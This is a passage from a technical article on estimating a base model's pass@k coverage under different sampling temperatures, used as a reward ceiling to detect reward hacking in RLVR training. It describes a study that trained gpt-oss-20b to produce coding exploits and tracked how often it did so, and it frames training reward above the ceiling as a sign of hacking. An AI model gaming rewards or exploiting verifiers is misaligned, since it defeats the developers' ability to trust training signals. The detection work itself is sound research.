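If 1,000 prompts all have p = 1/1,024, their true pass@256 is 22%. With 1,024 samples per prompt, about 368 of the prompts will have no successes by chance alone. The formula gives these 368 prompts a ceiling of 0.2%, about a hundred times below the true value. A run could easily exceed that ceiling through ordinary learning, which the team would mistake for reward hacking.

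The remedy is to draw a second batch of samples for the chosen prompts and compute the limit from that batch alone. In the example, 1,024 new samples per prompt would produce about 368 successes, and even 64 per prompt would produce about 23, which is enough to reveal the error.

The second batch adds fairly few samples because it covers only part of the training set. If 150 of 1,000 prompts have no success in the first 1,024 samples, drawing 1,024 more for each of them increases the total number of samples by 15%. The limit on the mean pass@256 of those 150 prompts is then 0.5% if the second batch has no successes and 2.8% if it has ten.

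The group has to stay fixed after the second batch. Dropping the solved prompts and recalculating the limit for the rest would repeat the original mistake. A team doesn't need a second batch if it defines the group without looking at the samples, for example by problem source or by a difficulty label that came with the problems.

### The standard error for a whole training set

Estimated coverage is the average of the single-prompt estimates, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by the square of the number of prompts. At n = 4k, the worst-case standard error for one prompt is 0.222, so the standard error for 1,000 prompts is at most 0.222/√1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. Fang and colleagues give a worst-case 95% margin of ±1.9 points for the 500 problems of MATH500, also at n = 4k.

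The actual standard error is usually smaller, and it is easy to estimate when n is at least 2k. Write f(k) for C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the estimated chance that k samples all fail. For one prompt, an unbiased estimate of the variance is

f(k)² − f(2k).

The difference f(k)² − f(2k) is an unbiased estimate of the variance of f(k), because f(k)² has expected value (1 − p)^(2k) plus that variance and f(2k) has expected value (1 − p)^(2k). Adding the differences over all N prompts, taking the square root and dividing by N gives the standard error of the coverage. With n = 1,024 and k = 256, a prompt with one success contributes 0.0625 and a prompt with none contributes 0. The zeros don't bias the sum, because other prompts with similarly small p will have had a success and contribute more than their true variance.

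With n = k, the estimate for each problem is 0 or 1, and the standard error over N problems is at most √(C(1 − C)/N), where C is the coverage. Yue and colleagues measured a ceiling of 67.2% on 2,000 training problems, which gives a standard error of about 1 point even if they drew only 256 samples per problem. Sampling noise is therefore too small to account for the 25-point gap between that ceiling and the trained model.

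All of this assumes that the measurement covers the same prompts as the training run. If a run trains on 50,000 prompts and the team samples the base model on a random 1,000 of them, the result also depends on which prompts the team picked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance into prediction variance, which comes from sampling the model, and data variance, which comes from choosing the questions. The ordinary standard error, which is the standard deviation of the single-prompt estimates divided by the square root of the number of prompts, includes both.

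Confusing the two cases can make a large difference. Ye compared them using success rates fitted to the samples that Brown and colleagues published. The share of problems with at least a given number of successes out of 128 typically had about 6% as much variance on a fixed set of problems as on a random draw. A team that has measured every training prompt but uses the ordinary standard error can therefore report error bars several times too wide. A team that has measured a subsample but counts only the sampling noise reports error bars that are too narrow, which is worse because it leads the team to trust the ceiling too much.

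More samples per prompt cannot remove the variation between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example for pass@1 in which prompt difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one sample per prompt, two samples cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

For a subsample, measuring more prompts with fewer samples each is therefore usually better. A budget of about a million samples covers 1,000 prompts with 1,024 samples each or 4,000 prompts with 256 each. If coverage is 67% and most prompts have a pass@256 near 0 or 1, the standard error is about 1.5 points in the first design and 0.7 in the second. The second design loses most of the information about individual prompts, so it suits a team that only wants the overall ceiling.

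### What a run of 1,000 prompts costs

The table gives the cost at k = 256 for a fixed training set of 1,000 prompts, assuming an average output of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Samples per prompt | Total samples | Output tokens | Worst-case 95% margin for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (k) | 256,000 | 0.26 billion | ±3.1 points |
| 512 (2k) | 512,000 | 0.51 billion | ±2.0 points |
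| 1,024 (4k) | 1.02 million | 1.0 billion | ±1.4 points |
| 4,096 (16k) | 4.1 million | 4.1 billion | ±0.7 points |

Reasoning models often write much longer outputs, and the token count rises in proportion. At 8,000 tokens per output, drawing 1,024 samples for each of 1,000 prompts takes about 8.2 billion tokens.

Brown and colleagues approximate the computation for each token as two operations per model parameter, plus a term for attention that is small when outputs are short. For a model with 7 billion parameters, generating a billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. A processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second would need about 40 hours. At $1 per million output tokens, the same job would cost about $1,000. Brown and colleagues also note that drawing many samples for one prompt is more efficient than serving as many separate chat requests, because the samples share the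 processing of the prompt and can run in large batches.

Compared with the training run itself, the measurement is not small. The GRPO run by Yue and colleagues drew about 230 rollouts per prompt in 450 steps, so 1,024 samples per prompt would be more than four times the sampling of the run. (Training also has to compute updates to the model, which the measurement does not.)

A short screening batch can reduce the number of samples needed. If a prompt has eight or more successes in 64 samples, its pass@256 is almost certainly above 0.99, and the team can set its ceiling to 1. For each remaining prompt, the team draws 1,024 new samples and estimates the ceiling from those alone. If 600 of the 1,000 prompts reach eight successes in screening, the total is about 474,000 samples instead of 1.02 million, with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

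Sampling costs more on tasks with long interactions. Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, where the model has to fix real software issues over many steps, to limit costs. At their 2024 price of 0.72 cents per attempt for the cheapest model, 1,024 attempts on each of 1,000 such problems would have cost about $7,400, and the other two models they compared cost more than 15 times as much per attempt. If a run draws thousands of rollouts per prompt on tasks like these, reaching n = k may be unaffordable, in which case the team has to extrapolate from a smaller n.

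### Extrapolating with a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the curve exp(ak^b), with a and b fitted to the data. Both are negative when coverage rises toward 1, so −log(coverage) falls as a power of k. Plotting −log(coverage) against k on logarithmic axes then gives a straight line that one can extend to larger k. The curve fit most tasks and models well but some poorly, most clearly formal proofs in MiniF2F-MATH.

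The chance of failing a single prompt k times, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that the power law comes from averaging over prompts of different difficulty. As k grows, the easier prompts stop contributing failures, so the average depends on increasingly hard ones. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) for some positive b, then −log(coverage) falls as k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

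So a power law requires a particular distribution of very hard prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues give a counterexample from attempts to make Llama 3 8B produce harmful output. Every prompt eventually succeeded within the sampling budget, and without a tail of very hard prompts, −log(success rate) fell faster than any power law. A training set filtered by difficulty might have an equally unusual tail.

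*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why fitting a straight line to logarithms extrapolates badly. Regression assumes independent errors, but the estimates at different k all come from the same samples. For a single prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at any other. Regression also assumes equal variances, but for a prompt with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100.

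Another problem is that the power law may appear only at values of k beyond the data. If the failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2, for example, the first term accounts for 89% of failures at k = 1, but the second term is about 30 times larger at k = 1,000. A line fitted at small k follows the first term and predicts far too much coverage at large k.

### The beta-binomial method

One can also estimate how p varies across prompts and calculate coverage from that, rather than extending the coverage curve. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a scaled beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and some maximum. They used the fit to estimate the exponent of the power law, and on synthetic data their estimates had about a tenth of the relative error of regression.

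Kazdan and colleagues extended this method to predict pass@k itself and found it biased. When they fitted it to success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put too much weight on very hard prompts, which they attribute to the binning. Its predictions at large k were consistently too low, so using them as a reward ceiling would cause false alarms.

Their own method avoids the bins. It assumes that each p comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the number of successes c in n samples is binomial given p. The probability of observing c is then

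C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The method chooses the α and β that maximize the product of these probabilities over all prompts, and predicts

coverage at k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

This likelihood can handle prompts with no successes and values of n that differ between prompts. The second part of the method can therefore choose how many samples each prompt gets. At each step, it samples the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. It stops sampling easy prompts after a success or two and uses the remaining samples on hard ones. Choosing prompts this way would bias the standard estimator, but it does not distort this likelihood, because each choice depends only on results already observed.

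A lemma in the paper motivates the allocation. If the p values were known, the variance of the plug-in estimate, for large samples, would be lowest with the number of samples for each prompt proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

This peaks at p = 1/(2k), where the single-prompt variance is also highest. At k = 256, a prompt with p = 1/512 should get about 3.5 times as many samples as one with p = 0.01 and 2.8 times as many as one with p = 0.0001. A prompt with p = 0 should get none, since its results never vary. The practical rule instead prioritizes such prompts because they always have the fewest successes, and it gives them the whole remaining budget once every other prompt has succeeded. Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that adaptive sampling also lowers the variance of the beta-binomial prediction.

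### How accurate the predictions are

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on published data with 10,000 samples per problem, including Brown and colleagues' mathematics and coding samples and a set of attempts to elicit harmful output. They gave each method a small share of the samples and compared its predictions for k between 10 and 1,000 with the values from the full data. One comparison had a total budget of 10,000 samples, or about 78 for each of 128 problems.

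The beta-binomial method with adaptive sampling was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Regression was the least accurate and often predicted coverage above 1. However, the regression written out in the paper models coverage itself as a power of k. This makes it a weaker baseline than Brown and colleagues' original curve, which cannot exceed 1 when a is negative.

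Kazdan and colleagues report exact errors for a synthetic test with 64 problems, an average of four samples per problem and k = 1,000. The typical errors, converted from mean squared errors, were 0.4 points for the beta-binomial fit with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling, compared with 17 and 5 points for the binned method. Success rates in this test were uniform between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial model's main assumption was exactly true. On the real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit.

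Singh and Singh (2026) ran a more demanding check on Brown and colleagues' data in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They fitted the beta-binomial model to the success counts expected with 64 samples per problem, with no noise from the limited number of problems. The table restates their failure rates at k = 1,000 as coverage.

| Problems and model | Coverage from 10,000 samples | Beta-binomial prediction |
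|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 31.9% | 27.7% |

Singh and Singh stress the relative errors in the failure rate. On GSM8K, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of more than 85, because one very hard problem accounts for nearly all the failures. For a reward ceiling, the error in coverage matters more, and it is about 4 points or less in all four cases. Part of the CodeContests difference arises because the reference values add half a success and half a failure to each problem. This gives a small chance of success to the 87 of 140 problems that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts. If those problems count as unsolvable, the reference falls to 28.7%.

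Good predictions on these datasets do not guarantee good ones elsewhere. Singh and Singh prove that n samples per prompt determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n). Pass@k depends on the first k moments, so when k is larger than n, different distributions can produce identical data but different coverage, and adding prompts does not generally resolve the ambiguity. With 16 samples per problem, the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH would be compatible with any coverage from 83.2% to 99.9% at k = 1,000, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. With 64 samples, the range is about 0.2 percentage points wide.

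That narrow range assumes that the distribution of success counts is known exactly. For a real set of 128 problems with 16 samples each, Singh and Singh also derive a cruder interval that uses only the number of unsolved problems. It typically runs from 58% to nearly 100%. Ye similarly finds that, for k far above n, the data give a useful lower bound on coverage, but the upper bound is close to 1 if some problems are never solved.

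### Extrapolation and unsolvable prompts

A reward ceiling needs the upper bound, and the beta distribution is weak there because it gives every prompt some chance of success. Its predicted coverage therefore tends to 1 as k grows, whatever the data. But some training prompts are unsolvable. In Brown and colleagues' set of GSM8K problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to match the stored answer in 10,000 attempts on only one problem, and that answer was wrong.

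Kazdan and colleagues give a synthetic example where half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so true coverage is 0.5 at any large k. They report that with equal sampling the prediction is too high and improves slowly, while adaptive sampling corrects it quickly by concentrating on the impossible problems.

In this example, with 100 samples per problem, the best-fitting beta distribution has α of about 0.19 and β of about 1.4. It predicts a coverage of 0.64 at k = 256, 0.72 at k = 1,000 and 0.82 at k = 10,000. For a problem with no success in 100 samples, it predicts a pass@1,000 of about 0.36. The extrapolation error therefore raises the ceiling most on the prompts where a ceiling near zero would be most useful for detecting reward hacking.

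With 100 problems in the set and a fresh batch of 100 samples on each of the 50 impossible ones, the group limit on total coverage at k = 1,000 would be about 0.73. The beta-binomial model's best estimate of 0.72 is consistent with the data, but it is close to the highest value they allow.

Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version that adds a separate share of problems with p exactly 0. Predicted coverage can then level off below 1, which suits a training set with faulty prompts. Fitting this version still requires estimating how many of the unsolved problems are impossible rather than just very hard, which finite samples cannot determine without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

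For a ceiling at a k of a few hundred, drawing at least k samples per prompt is therefore worth the compute. If that takes too much compute, a beta-binomial fit, preferably checked first on a few dozen prompts with k samples each, gives a reasonable estimate for the set as a whole. For groups of unsolved prompts, the limit from a fresh batch of samples is safer than any fitted curve.

### Importance sampling of rare successes

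Importance sampling is another way to measure a small p. It draws outputs from a different distribution in which successes are more common, and weights each success by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the new distribution. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p if the new distribution can produce every output the original model can.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this on reward hacks in coding problems. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained a second copy to produce exploits without reasoning, had it generate reasoning anyway, and used the opening words of that reasoning to start the first model's outputs. They compared the weighted estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling.

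| Checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

At the early checkpoints, where exploits were rare, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates were within a small factor of the true value, although some probability estimates exceeded 1. The early estimates failed because the substitute matched the model poorly. The borrowed openings contained reasoning about exploits from the start, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits found by direct sampling had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. The method therefore rarely sampled the most likely routes to an exploit, and a few successes with very different weights determined the estimate.

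The same problem would arise with correct solutions, since a mathematics problem usually has many and nobody knows which ones the base model is most likely to write. An estimate of p that is too low by a factor of 1,000 would set the ceiling near zero for prompts that the model can solve, and the reward from honest training would exceed it. Importance sampling can still show that the model can solve a prompt when direct sampling finds no correct solution, because one valid success proves that p is above zero, but it cannot prove that the model is unable to solve a prompt.

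## How sampling temperature changes measured coverage

A prompt's success probability p depends on the model and on the sampling settings, especially temperature and top-p, so the same base model can have very different reward ceilings. Teams often measure coverage at different settings from those they use in training. Yue and colleagues, for example, measured pass@k at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during training.

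### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To sample at temperature T, the software divides the logits by T and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. This is equivalent to raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the model samples from its original distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likely tokens, while higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a larger share. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

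Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set value, such as 0.95, and gives all others a probability of zero. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that this is done because, even at T = 1, a model occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which can spoil the rest of the text.

The success probability p is the total probability of all outputs that the verifier accepts. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that raising an idealized temperature that rescales whole outputs increases p if the accepted outputs have a lower average score than the model's outputs in general, and decreases p if they have a higher one. Ordinary temperature works one token at a time, which can change which of two complete outputs is more likely, so this rule is only a rough guide.

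Two invented prompts illustrate how large the effects can be. The first requires a calculation with 100 steps. At each step, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and a single wrong token makes the final answer wrong. The second can be solved only if the first token is one that the model picks 4% of the time. After that token the model always succeeds, but the other 96% of the time it picks a token that never leads to a correct answer.

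| Settings | Long calculation, p | Long calculation, pass@256 | Unusual start, p | Unusual start, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0, no truncation | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.72 |
| T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.6 makes the long calculation easy but the unusual start eight times less likely. More samples can make up for that loss, since 1,000 samples at p = 0.005 still give a pass@k of 0.99. But if top-p sampling removes the token that opens the unusual start, as it does here, p is exactly zero and pass@k is zero for every k.

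A low temperature also makes top-p stricter, because common inference software applies the temperature first. With two possible tokens and a top-p of 0.95, top-p removes the less likely one at T = 1 if its probability is 5% or less. At T = 0.6, top-p removes it if its original probability is below about 15%, so this popular combination of settings can block a continuation that the model would choose about once in seven tries at T = 1.

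*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested combinations of the two settings on a model late in RLVR training, with 320 samples for each of 150 problems at each combination.

| Temperature | pass@1, top-p 0.90 | pass@1, no truncation | pass@64, top-p 0.90 | pass@64, no truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28.4% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| 1.0 | 27.4% | 26.7% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| 1.3 | 25.2% | 22.2% | 42.5% | 44.5% |
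| 1.6 | 15.4% | 10.7% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| 2.0 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 40.1% | 29.5% |

Up to a temperature of 1.6, truncation raised pass@1 and lowered pass@64. The four differences in pass@64 are each small enough to be noise, but all four are decreases. At 2.0, untruncated sampling produced mostly failures, and truncation raised both pass@1 and pass@64. The highest pass@64 in the sweep, 46.7%, also came at 2.0, with a different form of truncation called min-p. It removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, here 5%.

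### One prompt has the same best temperature at every k

If a prompt's success probability p is higher at temperature s than at temperature t, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, is lower at s for every k. The temperature with the highest pass@1 for a prompt therefore also has the highest pass@k for every k. Jeong credits this observation to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum et al., 2025).

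For independent samples from one prompt, more variety raises pass@k only if it increases the total probability of accepted outputs, and in that case it raises pass@1 too. This conflicts with the usual explanation for raising the temperature at large k, which is that many samples are useful only if they differ from one another.

If one temperature has at least as high a success rate per sample as another on every prompt in a set, it also gives at least as much coverage of the set at every k. The best temperature for the set can therefore change with k only if a lower temperature works better on some prompts and a higher one on others, as in the invented example.

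### Why the best temperature for a set usually rises with k

When a change in temperature slightly shifts p, the probability that a single sample solves a prompt, pass@k shifts by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. The same factor magnifies errors in a measured p. At k = 1 it equals 1 for every prompt. At k = 256 it is about 198 for a prompt with p = 0.001, 20 for one with p = 0.01, and practically zero for one with p = 0.5. Temperature therefore changes coverage at large k almost entirely through its effect on hard prompts, and if those do better at higher temperatures, coverage of the whole set rises.

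Jeong works through an example with two equally large groups of prompts and a temperature t between 0 and 1. The success probability is 0.60 − 0.30t for the easy prompts and 0.25 + 0.15t for the hard ones. At k = 1, coverage is the average of these probabilities, 0.425 − 0.075t, which is highest at t = 0.

For larger k, the average chance that all k samples fail is

½(0.40 + 0.30t)^k + ½(0.75 − 0.15t)^k.

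Setting the derivative to zero gives

(0.75 − 0.15t) / (0.40 + 0.30t) = 2^(1/(k−1)).

At k = 2, the right side is 2 and the solution is slightly below zero, so the best allowed temperature is still 0. At k = 10, the right side is about 1.08 and the solution is t = 0.67.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

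The limit, 7/9, is the temperature at which both groups have the same success probability. Any other temperature makes one group harder than the other, and at very large k the harder group accounts for nearly all the failures. Even at k = 10, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 increases coverage from 97.2% to 99.0%.

The best temperature can also fall as k grows. In Jeong's counterexample, a fifth of the prompts are "easy", with a success probability of 0.7 − 0.6t at temperature t, and the rest are "hard", with a probability of 0.2 + 0.6t. At k = 1, the best temperature is 1 because the gain on the hard prompts outweighs the loss on the smaller easy group. But at that temperature the success probability is only 10% on the easy prompts, compared with 80% on the hard ones. At larger k, failures on the easy prompts matter more, so the best temperature drops to 0.72 at k = 3 and toward 0.42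 at very large k.

Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as k increases if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must have a proportionally better effect (a larger gain or a smaller loss) on prompts with lower p, and coverage must have a single peak as temperature varies. Whether these conditions hold depends on the model and the prompts, and Jeong does not test them on real data.

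### What measurements show

The best-known measurement comes from the 2021 Codex paper, in which Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They advised choosing the temperature separately for each k. Recent models can show the same pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 increased the pass@8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 65.6% to 79.8% on 480 prompts, while its single-sample accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.7%.

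Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, made much more detailed measurements. They tested four models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, a set of multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. They tried 16 to 38 temperatures on each question, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2, and usually drew about 1,500 outputs per question at each temperature.

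Nearly all the questions had a single best temperature, and success became less likely further from it. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives the same output, so the success probability is either 1 or 0. As the temperature rises, the probability falls steadily for questions where it starts at 1, and rises to a peak and then declines for questions where it starts at 0.

Orly and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on the questions that take on the order of k samples to solve, a range spanning about a factor of 20. At k = 256, these are the questions the model solves between roughly once in 80 and once in 1,600 tries. The model solves much easier questions at almost any reasonable temperature and much harder ones at almost none.

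The temperature that maximizes pass@k for an instruction-tuned model can be much higher than the standard setting. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval coding benchmark with more tests. The model's pass@100 peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. At the paper's standard settings, a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, it was 85.1%. A ceiling estimated at those settings would have been about six points lower than one estimated at the best temperature.

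Even the peak coverage understated what the model could solve. Fithian and colleagues had the model write five different solutions to each problem, showing it the previous ones each time, and then fine-tuned it on all of them without checking whether they were correct. Its pass@100 at a temperature of 0.8 rose to 96.0%, although the error bars overlap with those of the peak.

A model that has had only pre-training may degrade at much lower temperatures. Yue and colleagues found that their base models got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the RLVR-trained ones stayed fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both kinds of model performed well there. That is reasonable for comparing the two, but they did not choose it to maximize coverage at k = 256.

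### Mixing temperatures

If different prompts favor different temperatures, a team can split its k samples among several. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible split for each k and compared it with single temperatures. Every fixed temperature was about 10% worse than the best split for at least some values of k. Most of the split's advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each k.

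Splitting samples across temperatures can lower coverage. Suppose two equally hard prompts have different best temperatures, and each is almost unsolvable at the other's. An equal split gives each prompt only half its samples at a useful temperature, so it beats a single compromise temperature only if a prompt's success probability is more than twice as high at its best temperature as at the compromise. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperature ranges of different questions usually overlap a good deal, and that this overlap shrinks slowly as questions get harder.

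Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report larger gains in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, drawing 1,024 samples at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus a single sample at 0. They counted a problem as solved if any of these samples succeeded, and coverage was on average 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 samples at 0.6. But they used about 12,000 samples to get the higher figure, so much of the gain could come from the extra samples.

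Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature on AIME 2025. The additional samples produced more correct answers, but when they used GPT-5 to check the reasoning, it classified these as lucky guesses. Varying the temperature added 6.7 points, or two of the 30 problems. This is evidence that temperature has a real effect, though on very few problems.

Their evidence that some problems are solvable only at certain temperatures is weaker. In their main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 tries at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two successes would still come from the same temperature half the time.

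### Varying the first token instead

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tried a more targeted way to vary a model's outputs. They started each answer with one of the model's eight most likely first tokens, chosen with equal probability, and let the model continue normally. The idea is that the opening word often commits a model to one style of reasoning. They compared this method with sampling at temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 on two small models at several stages of fine-tuning.

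| Model and stage | k | Varied first token | T = 1.3 | T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 1 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 1 | 64 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 8 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 8 | 64 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| EvoLM-1B, epoch 1 | 64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| EvoLM-1B, epoch 8 | 64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Varying the first token was clearly better early in fine-tuning, when high temperatures ruined many outputs. By epoch 8, the two methods differed by at most two points at any k when the temperature was 1.3. They were about even at k = 64 by the end of fine-tuning, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that varying the first token consistently beats temperature sampling.

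This method can overestimate the reward ceiling because it can make rare openings much more common than they are in training. If the model samples a first token once in 1,000 tries, the method uses it once in eight, which can raise p by a factor of up to 125. A success found this way shows that the model can produce a solution, but the training run might never sample it.

### Which temperature to use for a ceiling

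The natural starting point is the training temperature, because the base model's pass@k reflects a run's chance of finding a solution only if both use the same sampling settings. If a solution begins in an unusual way, measuring at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 can give a ceiling of zero, even when training at temperature 1.0 without truncation would find the solution about once in 25 tries. Ordinary learning would then exceed the measured ceiling and look like reward hacking.

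The run's mean reward before training has changed the model can be used to check that its sampling settings match those of the pass@k estimate. It should equal the base model's average pass@1 on the same prompts, apart from sampling noise. If it doesn't, the two pipelines differ in temperature, truncation or something else.

Sampling at the training temperature can still give a ceiling that is too low, because RLVR usually makes a model's outputs less random, which can have an effect similar to lowering the temperature. On the AMC23 mathematics benchmark, Yue and colleagues had to raise a trained model's temperature to 0.9 to match the randomness of its base model at 0.6. The long calculation has a pass@256 of only 0.01 at T = 1, but a model that learns from other prompts to make fewer slips could solve it honestly.

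Using the best single temperature reduces this risk but gives a looser ceiling. A mixture usually gives an even looser one. The table compares the options on the two invented prompts, with 256 samples in each case and no truncation.

| Choice of temperature | Long calculation | Unusual start | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training temperature, 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best single temperature, about 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
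| Half the samples at 0.6 and half at 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The example exaggerates the differences, since real training sets contain many prompts that are easy or impossible at any temperature, but the order is typical. The training temperature gives the lowest ceiling, so it detects the most hacking but also gives the most false alarms. If the training temperature is among the candidates, the best single temperature can't give a lower true ceiling than it for the whole set, but can for individual prompts. A well-chosen mixture gives few false alarms but misses the most hacking.

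A practical compromise is to estimate the overall ceiling at the training settings and use a mixture of temperatures to decide which prompts are out of reach. The overall ceiling is usually well above the reward of an honest run, so a modest underestimate does little harm. For prompts with a ceiling near zero, any underestimate can cause a false alarm. Before treating such a prompt as unsolvable, a team should also sample it at a lower temperature, such as 0.6, without top-p. The limits for groups of prompts with no successes then apply to each temperature separately, using only the samples drawn at that temperature.

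There is less reason to include temperatures far above the training temperature. A run that samples at temperature 1.0 and becomes less random over time moves away from the outputs that appear at 2.6, so counting those outputs would raise the ceiling by including solutions the run is unlikely to find.

Estimating a mixture takes a small change to the standard formula. Suppose the ceiling allows k₁ samples at one temperature and k₂ at another, and the team has drawn n₁ and n₂ samples, of which the verifier accepted c₁ and c₂. The unbiased estimate is

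1 − [C(n₁ − c₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − c₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)].

Each bracket is an unbiased estimate of the probability that all samples at that temperature fail, and these probabilities multiply because the samples are independent. k₁ + k₂ should equal the k of the ceiling. For example, taking 256 samples at each of 12 temperatures gives a ceiling at k = 3,072, which is looser than one at k = 256 simply because k is larger.

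### Choosing the temperature without raising the ceiling

Picking the temperature with the highest estimated coverage biases that estimate upward if the same samples are used for both the choice and the estimate. Each estimate contains random error, and the highest one tends to have an error in the upward direction. If 12 temperatures all have the same true coverage, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.7 points, the highest estimate will be about 1.1 points too high on average. The 91.0% that Fithian and colleagues report at a temperature of 2.6 is the highest of 12 estimates, so it is probably a little too high.

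A bias of about a point hardly matters for a whole training set, but the bias is much larger if a team picks the best temperature separately for each prompt. For example, if a prompt has p = 0.0001 at each of five temperatures, its true pass@256 is 0.025 at all of them. With 1,024 samples at each temperature, there is a 40% chance of at least one success across the five, and a single success gives an estimate of 0.25 at that temperature. The highest of the five estimates averages about 0.10, four times the true value.

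The remedy, as with choosing a group of unsolved prompts, is to choose the temperature on one batch of samples and estimate the ceiling on another. A team could compare five temperatures on 200 prompts with 512 samples each (512,000 samples in total), then discard those samples and measure the ceiling with new ones at the chosen temperature. The comparison will not always find the best temperature, but a wrong choice between two similar temperatures reduces coverage only slightly, and the estimate from the new samples is unbiased for whichever temperature the team chose.

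The prompts used to compare temperatures don't have to match the training set closely. Orly and colleagues tested this by randomly reweighting the questions, choosing temperatures on the reweighted set, and applying them to the original one. Even with severe reweighting, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% of the performance. The comparison does need enough prompts with a solve rate of about one in k, because those prompts determine the best temperature.

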